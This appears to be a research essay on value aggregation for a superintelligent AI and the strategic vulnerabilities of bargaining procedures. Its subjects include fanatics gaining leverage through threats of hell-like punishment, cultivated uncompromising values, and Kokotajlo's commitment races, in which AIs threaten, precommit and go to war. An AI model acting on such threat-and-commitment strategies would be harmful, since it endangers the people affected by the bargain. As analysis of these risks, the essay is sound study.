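The best-known proposal for bargaining of this kind relies on a similar lottery. Bostrom (2009) suggested it in *Moral uncertainty* for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates make deals and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

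If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, theories with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom's remedy is to have the delegates believe that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to negotiate with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unpopular option that won by chance.

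Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives a 40% probability to a theory on which only human welfare matters. It favors the pie because she would enjoy it most. A theory that also counts the welfare of pigs gets 30%, one that counts both pigs and clams gets 10%, and a flat prohibition on pork gets 20%. If Kira followed the most probable theory, she would order the pie. In the parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly object to the pie and 10 strongly object to the clams. They all have a reason to bargain with the others, and Newberry and Ord expect them to settle on the curry, which few of them like best but nobody strongly opposes.

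Such deals are easier when the delegates discuss many questions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally probable theories and two decisions, where a different decision matters much more under each theory. If the delegates bargain over each decision separately, Nash's rule settles each one by a coin toss. If they bargain over both together, each delegate gets their way on the decision that matters more under their theory.

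Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism. A theory's probability determines how many delegates it has, and it doesn't get more by treating everything as enormously important. Delegates who use their influence on one question have less left for others.

Arbital's proposal for CEV applies the same idea to people, with delegates representing them. According to Arbital, vegans wouldn't need to seize control of an AI that follows CEV to protect animals. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

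### Delegates who want to harm others

A small group that strongly wants to do harm has even more leverage than one that wants to prevent it. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. Their delegates will vote for this punishment unless they can get something they consider better. The other delegates believe that even a few votes might decide the outcome, so they will concede almost anything to change those votes. They agree to vote for a lesser punishment, which may still be dreadful. This option then gets the most votes, and the AI carries it out.

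The trick meant to prevent flukes makes this worse. The fanatics have too few votes to win under the real voting rule, but the other delegates give in for fear that the fanatics could win, and their own votes then bring about a real punishment.

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the AI followed the wishes of one randomly chosen person, each of the other 99% would have a 99% chance of heaven (+1) and a 1% chance of hell (−100). The average is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing (0). The hostile 1% could therefore demand that the AI use all resources as they wish in exchange for not creating hell, and the other 99% would be better off accepting.

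Nothing at all is the worst offer the 99% would accept, and a particular rule might give them more. As a rough illustration, suppose the AI uses Nash's rule and gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population, much as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight moral theories by their probability. The AI then maximizes

(gain of the 99%)^0.99 × (gain of the 1%)^0.01

where the disagreement point is a random choice of one person to decide. Suppose also that the hostile 1% value hell for everyone else at 2, all the resources without hell at 1, and heaven for the others at 0.

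| Value of hell to the others | What the others expect from the random choice | Resources the hostile 1% gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.89 | 2% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 3% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

A merely selfish 1%, who would take everything if chosen but wouldn't hurt anyone, would get 1%.

With Yudkowsky's numbers, this rule gives the hostile group about three times its proportional share, which is far from the whole future. But the group's share grows quickly as the harm gets worse, and Cederborg points out that a clever AI could always think of something worse. Even one fanatic in a million lowers everyone else's expectations as much as Yudkowsky's 1% do if the punishment is 10,000 times as bad.

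The group also gets more if it wants hell more intensely. In the second row, a group that valued hell at 50 would get about half of all resources, and one that valued it at 100 would get practically everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach a similar conclusion about moral theories. Nash's rule can choose a very improbable theory's favorite option if failing to agree would be far worse than giving in for the opposing theory, but hardly any worse for the improbable one.

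Yudkowsky's example requires that the hostile people want hell "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". If a person only pretends to want it to get concessions, the AI will see that they don't, and their delegate will have no reason to vote for it. In the reputational models, the pretender did slightly better than someone who really was obstinate, but here the pretender gains nothing and all the gain goes to people who mean it.

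Obstinacy and hostility are also separate traits. Ruth refused to compromise but wished Sam no harm, and the coin toss left her with less than half the surplus. Cederborg's fanatics are willing to compromise, since they accept a lesser punishment. They win because other people are terrified of what they would do if chosen. They would lose nothing by carrying out their threat, because it is what they want most, whereas a country that carried out its threat in Abreu and Pearce's tariff example would hurt itself as well as its rival.

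For the same reason, a common remedy for threats doesn't work against the fanatics. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, discusses a rule under which each side picks a fallback plan in case talks fail, and the two sides split the gain from agreeing. If you find a way to hurt someone without any loss to yourself, and they would pay $1,000 to avoid it, this rule lets you collect $500. Diffractor suggests allowing only fallback plans that each side would really want to carry out if the talks failed. That would exclude a cruelty invented just to frighten others, but not the fanatics' plan, which they would really want to carry out.

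### Other voting rules

The designer could drop the lottery and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. The fanatics would lose their leverage, but as Cederborg notes, any united majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. If 51% slightly preferred that the other 49% suffer, the AI would make them suffer. In ordinary politics, such a majority would have to fear resistance or civil war, but with a powerful AI on its side it would have nothing to fear, so even a very mild preference could be enough for it to act.

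Adding up everyone's preferences has a different weakness. The designer has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, so that nobody counts for more just because their numbers are bigger. One method rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread across the possible outcomes. Cederborg imagines a man, Bob, who wants one exact outcome and considers all others equally worthless. Bob's utilities are the same for nearly every outcome, so the method magnifies his single preference enormously to give him the same variance as other people.

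Suppose there are 10^20 possible outcomes, and everyone except Bob likes half of them and dislikes the other half. After rescaling, the gap between Bob's favorite and any other outcome is 10 billion, while the gap between an ordinary person's best and worst outcomes is 2. Bob can therefore outvote nearly 5 billion people who dislike his favorite. He wins without threatening anybody, because he will accept no substitute. This rule rewards pure obstinacy more than any of the others.

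Cederborg would instead limit which preferences the AI considers. The AI would ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish Steve, and his delegate would have no reason to make concessions to them.

Cederborg illustrates a drawback of this limit with Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else would like Dave to stop enjoying this. They agree about everything else, feel no more strongly about it than he does, and see nothing wrong with changing him. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, while one that followed Cederborg's rule would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that protecting individuals in this way means giving up the idea of an AI that does what humanity as a whole wants. Many people would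 probably accept that, but they would first have to agree on which preferences are about Steve, including whether someone's wish for a religious law to apply to the whole country counts as one.

### When everyone has a veto

A designer could also let everyone veto changes that would leave them worse off. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one person and makes nobody worse off. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), the researcher known as Davidad proposes Nash's rule with a randomly chosen dictator as the disagreement point. When Cederborg raised his objection, Davidad replied that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligent AI. The dictator could not choose to have heretics tortured, since that would make them worse off.

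Cederborg answered that there might then be no outcome left that everyone would accept. He imagines two men, Gregg and Jeff, who belong to different religions. Each believes that an AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty. They disagree about who is a heretic, and everyone in the world is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that improves anyone's life is therefore unacceptable to Gregg or to Jeff, so two such people among billions are enough to rule out every improvement.

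Such a veto doesn't benefit the people who use it, because Gregg doesn't get his punishments either. But someone nearly that stubborn can gain a lot, as an example from one of Cederborg's critics shows. Ten people have one cake each, and an AI can make 20 more. Nine are heretics who just want cake. The tenth is a fanatic who dislikes a heretic getting a cake exactly as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets 11 of the new cakes and the heretics get one each, all ten people are better off.

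The critic admits that this isn't especially fair. The fanatic has to get at least 10 of the 20 cakes, or he will be worse off. If he minded each heretic's cake nine times as much as he enjoyed his own, he would need at least 18. If he minded it 99 times as much, he would need 19.8. But if, like Gregg, he would rather have no AI than one that left heretics unpunished, no improvement would be possible, and he would get no new cakes. He therefore gets the most by being almost impossible to satisfy. Cederborg draws the same conclusion about any group small enough to have Pareto improvements, and expects people who are "just barely possible to bribe" to dominate the outcome.

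The critic also replies that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that most fanatics can tolerate some improvement in a heretic's life. Fanatics might also change their views once they knew all the facts and had considered every argument, as CEV requires. The critic initially estimated about a 20% chance that absolute demands would rule out every improvement.

Cederborg replies that only a few fanatics have to stay as they are, so it doesn't matter what most would do. The attitudes behind an absolute demand are also common. Many people think that failing in certain duties makes someone evil, and many care deeply about who is in charge, regardless of what they themselves gain. Cederborg is surely right that some living people hold such views and allow no exceptions. Nobody knows whether any of them would still do so after the kind of hypothetical reflection that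 CEV involves, so it would be risky to choose a procedure that fails if even two of them did.

The critic eventually agreed that a person like this could block everything if options were compared with a world without superintelligent AI, and proposed comparing them instead with an AI that exists but does nothing. Someone who objects to living under an unethical AI would then have no reason to prefer the status quo, since the AI would already be there. Cederborg responds that some people wouldn't regard an AI that never acts as in charge of anything, so they would still prefer an inactive AI to one that acted wrongly, and could still veto every action.

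The critic also suggested ignoring any preference that other people be worse off. To show that a deadlock doesn't require hostility, Cederborg imagines two followers of the ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Long ago, builders used the stones of an old temple for a newer one, which later fell down too. Intef believes that anyone who can must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anybody harm, and almost nobody else would mind which temple the AI rebuilt. But each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilt the other temple or left the stones where they are.

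Cederborg thinks it would be more promising to let people veto only what the AI wants for them personally. Intef and Ahmose would then have no veto over the stones, and the AI could go ahead with everything else. It would still need another rule to decide which temple to rebuild.

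## What happens if everyone can cultivate uncompromising values beforehand?

Ruth, Gregg and Intef didn't adopt their values to win anything. But if people expect an AI to bargain over their idealized values, some may try to become less compromising beforehand. This adds an earlier stage to the game, in which other people can harden their values too.

Cultivating uncompromising values to win a larger share works only if four conditions hold. The new values have to survive idealization, which is an open question, since a person who knew everything the AI knew would also know why they had come to hold them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) argues that fanatics' values might well survive, because many fanatics wish to be more devout rather than more open-minded, but values adopted for advantage may be easier to dislodge. The AI's procedure also has to count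 the new values, whatever their origin. Not too many other people can have done the same thing. Finally, whatever the person gains for the new values has to be worth having by the standards of the old ones.

### Two people deciding whether to harden

With the numbers from Ruth and Sam's case, Nash's rule gives two people with ordinary values half the surplus each. If one of them comes to feel about shares below 0.7 as Ruth does, that person gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both do, neither gets anything. The AI could offer to toss a coin for the 0.7, but for each person losing would be at least 4/3 times as bad as winning would be good, so both would prefer no deal.

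| | The other stays ordinary | The other hardens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person who stays ordinary gets | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A person who hardens gets | 0.7 | 0 |

These payoffs are shares of the surplus, so they measure success by the values people had before.

Suppose neither person can see what the other is doing, and the other hardens with probability h. Staying ordinary is then worth 0.5(1 − h) + 0.3h, and hardening is worth 0.7(1 − h). The two are equal when h is 0.4. In the only equilibrium where both people behave alike, each hardens with probability 0.4 and expects 0.42. Of 100 such pairs, on average 36 split the surplus equally, 48 split it 0.7 to 0.3, and 16 deadlock. Although both people use the chance to harden sensibly, each expects 0.08 less than if neither had it.

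There are also two equilibria in which one person cultivates uncompromising values and the other doesn't. But if their positions are identical, they have no basis for deciding which of them should give way.

The loss grows with the share that a hardened person can win. If a hardened person gets a share a when bargaining with an ordinary one, and two hardened people always deadlock, each person hardens with probability 2a − 1 and expects a share of 2a(1 − a).

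| Hardened person's share against an ordinary one | Probability of hardening | Each expects | Deadlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 4% |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 36% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 64% |

Under Nash's rule with lotteries, people could avoid deadlock by hardening a little less. In Ruth's case, K measured how much worse she found a compromise than no deal. If K is just below 1, a hardened person still gets 0.7 from an ordinary one about 96% of the time, for an average share of 0.675. Two hardened people would accept a coin toss, which gives each 0.5 on average. If everyone hardened exactly that much, nobody would lose on average and nobody could gain by changing.

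But this requires a precise fit, because two people deadlock whenever the product of their Ks exceeds 1. A person who is sure the other will choose a K of 1/2 can choose one of nearly 2, and then wins the 0.7 two times out of three. Choosing how much to hate compromise therefore brings back the problem from the house sale. Many different divisions can be equilibria, and a small misjudgment leaves both sides with nothing.

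### Hardening that is costly or visible

Suppose hardening reduces a person's payoff by 0.1 of the surplus, perhaps through years of self-discipline or lost friends. In the game with 0.7 at stake, each person then hardens with probability 0.2, the chance of deadlock falls to 4%, and each expects 0.46 after subtracting the loss. If the loss rises to 0.2, nobody hardens and everyone gets 0.5. Both people would therefore welcome a tax on hardening, even though they would sometimes pay it.

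Making hardening unreliable doesn't work as well. If the new values survive idealization only one time in four but a failed attempt leaves a person no worse off, both people will try. Each then expects 0.47, and about 6% of pairs deadlock.

If one person can harden first and prove it, the other gets 0.3 by staying ordinary and nothing by hardening too, so they should stay ordinary. This prevents deadlock, but it makes being first worth 0.4 more than being second. Suppose both spend resources to harden sooner, the bigger spender wins, and neither gets back what they spent. In the standard analysis of such contests, they spend a combined 0.4 on average, so each expects only 0.3. That is less than the 0.42 each would expect if they hardened in secret.

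Hardening is visible in the relevant sense only if people can see one another's values while there is still time to respond. An AI that reads everyone's values at the end doesn't make this possible. Even if people could see one another's values in time, they might not respond as the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders in an ultimatum game bound themselves in much the same way whether or not they knew that the proposer had already done so.

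### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that AIs could end up in a similar race to commit first. It considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats. If two of them play Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other will then swerve.

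An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, because it will then adapt to the other's. So an agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time. The disadvantage of learning first rewards agents for committing before they have thought very hard. Both would be better off if they learned more before committing, but neither wants to still be thinking when the other commits.

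In Kokotajlo's example of a bad outcome, two AIs each resolve to resist and punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's rule would give. The other instead uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Years later they meet, regard each other as bullies, and go to war.

Two uncompromising AIs might lose the whole surplus over a small disagreement. Suppose one AI values shares in proportion to their size, and the other values a share at its square root. Nash's rule gives the first AI 0.667 of the surplus, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the second 0.382. If each insists on the share its preferred rule gives it, their claims add up to 1.049, about a twentieth more than the surplus, so they reach no agreement and lose all of it.

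Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. An AI can make devastating commitments more easily than a person can, because it can change its code. But in the discussion of the post, Kokotajlo expected AIs to handle such situations better than people do. Applying the idea to human values is an inference. People change more slowly, so their race would take years or generations, but they would face a similar pressure. If a movement waits to learn whether an AI will count hardened values, a rival may have already raised its children to hold them.

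### Refusing to reward it

A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that committing to a demand works only if the other side gives in. If half is fair and one person insists on 0.7, the other can accept with a probability just below 5/7. The first person then expects slightly less than 0.5, and would have done better to ask for half.

In the cultivation game, if everyone knew that ordinary people would respond like this, nobody would have a reason to harden. But an ordinary person who responds this way to a hardened one expects 0.21 instead of 0.30. This loss is small if one person in 100 is uncompromising whatever the incentives, since it lowers an ordinary person's average by less than 0.001.

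*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written by Anthony DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), has drawn the same objection and a reply. The objection is that it would be irrational for an agent, Bob, to commit to threatening someone he knows will never give in. The reply is that Bob may have committed earlier, when he expected the other person to follow a different policy. With cultivated values, the gap between committing and bargaining could be very long. Parents who harden a child's values are guessing how an AI will treat those values decades later, and if they guess wrong, the child is still uncompromising.

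Designers of an AI could reduce this problem by announcing their rule early. They could promise that anyone who insists on 0.7 will get it with a probability of at most 5/7, however much that person hates compromise. Nash's rule already gives Ruth those odds when K is 0. But if her K is above 2.5, she would rather have no deal than take the gamble, so she would have a reason to oppose the rule while governments were still negotiating the procedure.

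### A model that treats values as commitments

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) treats these early moves as part of the bargain. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that sets their demand and their fallback plan if talks fail. Before choosing, an AI can commit to picking from a limited set of programs. It can also open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing, for example by thinking longer. The bargaining itself starts once each knows which program the other has chosen. They divide the resource as demanded if their demands are compatible, and otherwise both carry out their fallback plans, which might include fighting.

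DiGiovanni explicitly counts changes to an agent's values as commitments, so hardening one's values is the same kind of move in this model as signing a binding promise. However, a person who has hardened their values no longer wants to get out of the commitment.

An AI may have a reason to avoid seeing what the other side has committed to. Suppose Alice wants to follow a sophisticated program but can't yet bind herself to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will see it and adapt. He has less to gain from this if she makes sure that she can't see his commitment. DiGiovanni points out the risk that Bob may also be making sure that he can't see hers.

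Commitments can also be conditional. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Human values could in principle have a similar form. A person might insist on 0.7 from ordinary people but be satisfied with half from anyone equally stubborn. If everyone in the cultivation game had such values, each would get half and nobody would deadlock.

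It is hard to imagine a faith that considers its claims absolute except against other absolute claims. Other people might also doubt that its followers would make this exception, since Althaus and colleagues think that fanatics' threats are more believable than their promises. An AI that could read the followers' values could at least check whether they would.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly, as they would in equilibrium. Wrong guesses can change the outcome of the cultivation game. If both people think the other has a 20% chance of hardening, each expects 0.56 from hardening and 0.46 from staying ordinary, so both harden and they deadlock every time. If both put the chance at 60%, both stay ordinary and get half. The average of 0.42 applies only if people have learned that the true figure is 40%. The students in Jena had 16 rounds to learn what their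 opponents would do, but people who cultivate values for an AI's one major bargain would have no practice rounds.

The model leaves out private information and reputation, which are central to Abreu and Gul's theory. DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information to change much about which remedies are most promising. That seems reasonable for delegates inside an AI, but less so for the governments that have to agree on the AI's procedure, because governments can still bluff. A government could cultivate uncompromising values in some of its citizens, exaggerate how many hold them, and cite the exaggerated number as a reason not to concede.

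Bargainers with strong commitments can still reach agreement. In Dutta's model, where backing down from a demand carries a penalty, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As the penalty becomes very large, the only outcome is the one chosen by Ehud Kalai's bargaining rule, which in its simplest form gives both sides equal gains on a common scale. But those bargainers choose their demands and can still back down if they accept the penalty, whereas a person whose values have changed may see no reason to back down at all.

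### Making deadlock less destructive

DiGiovanni's preferred remedy is the "safe Pareto improvement", which the research agenda defines as a change to the parties' bargaining strategies that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could keep their demands but agree to settle any clash between them by means less destructive than war. They wouldn't need to agree on what is fair, and neither would gain bargaining power over the other.

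The safer fallback may do harm if people can still choose their values after they hear about it. Suppose that in the cultivation game two hardened people get 0.2 each instead of nothing. Hardening is now less dangerous, so each person hardens with probability 2/3 and expects 0.37 instead of 0.42. If two hardened people get 0.3 each, everyone hardens and gets 0.3. A fallback worth 0.5 to each, such as a coin toss for the larger share, would also lead everyone to harden, but they would lose nothing on average.

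This calculation suggests that a designer who offers a fallback should either make it nearly as good as an ordinary agreement or introduce it after people's values are fixed. The calculation isn't a counterexample to DiGiovanni's definition, which compares outcomes for strategies the parties already have.

If every party has a veto, deadlock becomes more likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with an independent 1% chance of having hardened, and any two hardened groups make agreement impossible. The bargain then fails about 26% of the time. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study parties who can declare in advance that they will reject any share below some threshold, where each declaration binds only with a certain probability. If agreement has to be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium that wastes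 some of the surplus, and efficient equilibria exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the parties are few enough. Under any majority or supermajority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, but a majority can then impose its terms on everyone else.

### Discounting values by their origin

Another remedy is for the AI to ignore values that people adopted for strategic reasons. This idea came up in the discussion of Armstrong's *CEV-inspired models* (2011), which proposed a simple version of CEV. It scores each person's best possible outcome as 1 and their worst as 0, and the AI chooses the outcome with the highest total score.

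One reader objected that people would gain by changing their values to be flat at both ends and steep near the amount they expected to get. If Ruth and Sam each value a share in proportion to its size, their total value is 1 for every division, and the AI has no reason to favor either. If Ruth instead cares only about getting at least 0.7, the AI can raise the total to 1.3 by giving her exactly 0.7. She could get 0.9 just as easily by caring only about getting at least 0.9.

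If Sam follows her example, the AI can satisfy only one of them, and the total is 1 whichever it chooses. There is no deadlock, and if the AI chooses by coin toss, each gets half on average. Everyone therefore has a reason to become uncompromising under this rule, but if they become equally uncompromising, they replace an equal split with a gamble in which the winner takes nearly everything.

Readers then suggested looking at the causes of people's values, but saw that it was unclear how far back to look. One asked whether children should benefit if a parent had genetically altered their values in the womb.

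A more precise suggestion was to work out what people would have valued if they had expected the AI to follow one randomly chosen person's wishes, and then have the AI apply a more efficient rule to those values. People expecting a random choice would gain nothing by cultivating uncompromising values, because whoever is chosen gets everything they want anyway. Since the AI would use the values people would have had in that hypothetical case, cultivating uncompromising values in reality would give no one an advantage.

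Going back to a person's earlier values works well for an adult who became uncompromising last year, but much less well for a child raised from birth in an uncompromising faith. The child has no earlier values, so the AI would be bargaining for a person who never existed. The AI would also have to treat neighbors with identical beliefs differently. It would count a child's faith if the parents were simply devout but not if they were thinking of the bargain, and many parents would have both motives.

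### Who could do it

Few people could make themselves uncompromising just by deciding to. Kokotajlo mentions Inigo Montoya, the fictional avenger in *The Princess Bride*, who formed a lifelong commitment only after his father was murdered. Kokotajlo also once resolved to follow a demanding theory of rational choice from then on, and was later glad that it had been impossible to make the resolution binding.

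Movements and states have better means of cultivating uncompromising values, such as schools, rituals, propaganda and punishment. Althaus and colleagues note that communism, at its peak, had captured states containing over a third of humanity, and that the Nazi party went from its founding to the Holocaust in less than 25 years. These movements show that organizations can spread such values within a generation, though they weren't trying to influence a future AI. Members may also compete to prove their devotion, which pushes a movement's demands further than anyone planned.

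A movement to cultivate uncompromising values might find some people who already lean that way. Althaus and colleagues analyzed answers from 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that if there were no hell, we should create one for evil people, and said elsewhere that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. The questions were abstract, the samples came from online panels and many other people answered inconsistently, so these figures are a poor guide to what anyone would insist on in a real bargain.

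A group could also gain delegates by having more children before the AI runs, because Arbital defines CEV in terms of the people who exist at that time. Althaus and colleagues note that religious fundamentalists already tend to have more children than secular people.

In the cultivation game, when one side becomes more uncompromising, the other has a reason to stay flexible. Real movements often harden in response to each other instead. According to Althaus and colleagues, the Communists and Nazis in Weimar Germany together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933, and each side's violence helped the other recruit. If groups respond to a rival's fanaticism by becoming more fanatical themselves, deadlock could be much more common than the 16% in the game.

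Conviction can also fade. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators whose commitments wear off at random times and who can then make new ones, which leads to a war of attrition. A movement that had to hold out indefinitely would also have to keep its conviction from fading, but if an AI reads everyone's values on a known date, that conviction has to last only until then.

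### Whether converts would serve the original aim

Suppose the leaders of a movement want land to house their followers, and teach them that a particular region is sacred. The followers will hold out for 0.7 of it, and will refuse to exchange it for better land elsewhere, even though the leaders would have accepted the exchange. Without hardening, the leaders would split the region equally with an ordinary opponent, so hardening benefits them only if they value the followers' 0.7 at more than 0.5. The plan therefore leaves them worse off if they consider more than about 29% of the winnings wasted, even if the other side never hardens.

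Leaders may not be able to soften the demand later. Althaus and colleagues point out that Jewish and Muslim fundamentalists have each assassinated leaders on their own side who were willing to compromise over the Holy Land.

An AI that reads values would also see that a cynical leader doesn't share the faith, so the leader's own delegate would bargain like an ordinary person's, while the followers' delegates would win things the leader may not want. Cultivating uncompromising values therefore appeals most to people who already believe most of what they teach. They would want their children to share their faith even if no AI bargained over it, so they lose little by trying, and an AI that examined their motives might find no strategic ones to discount.
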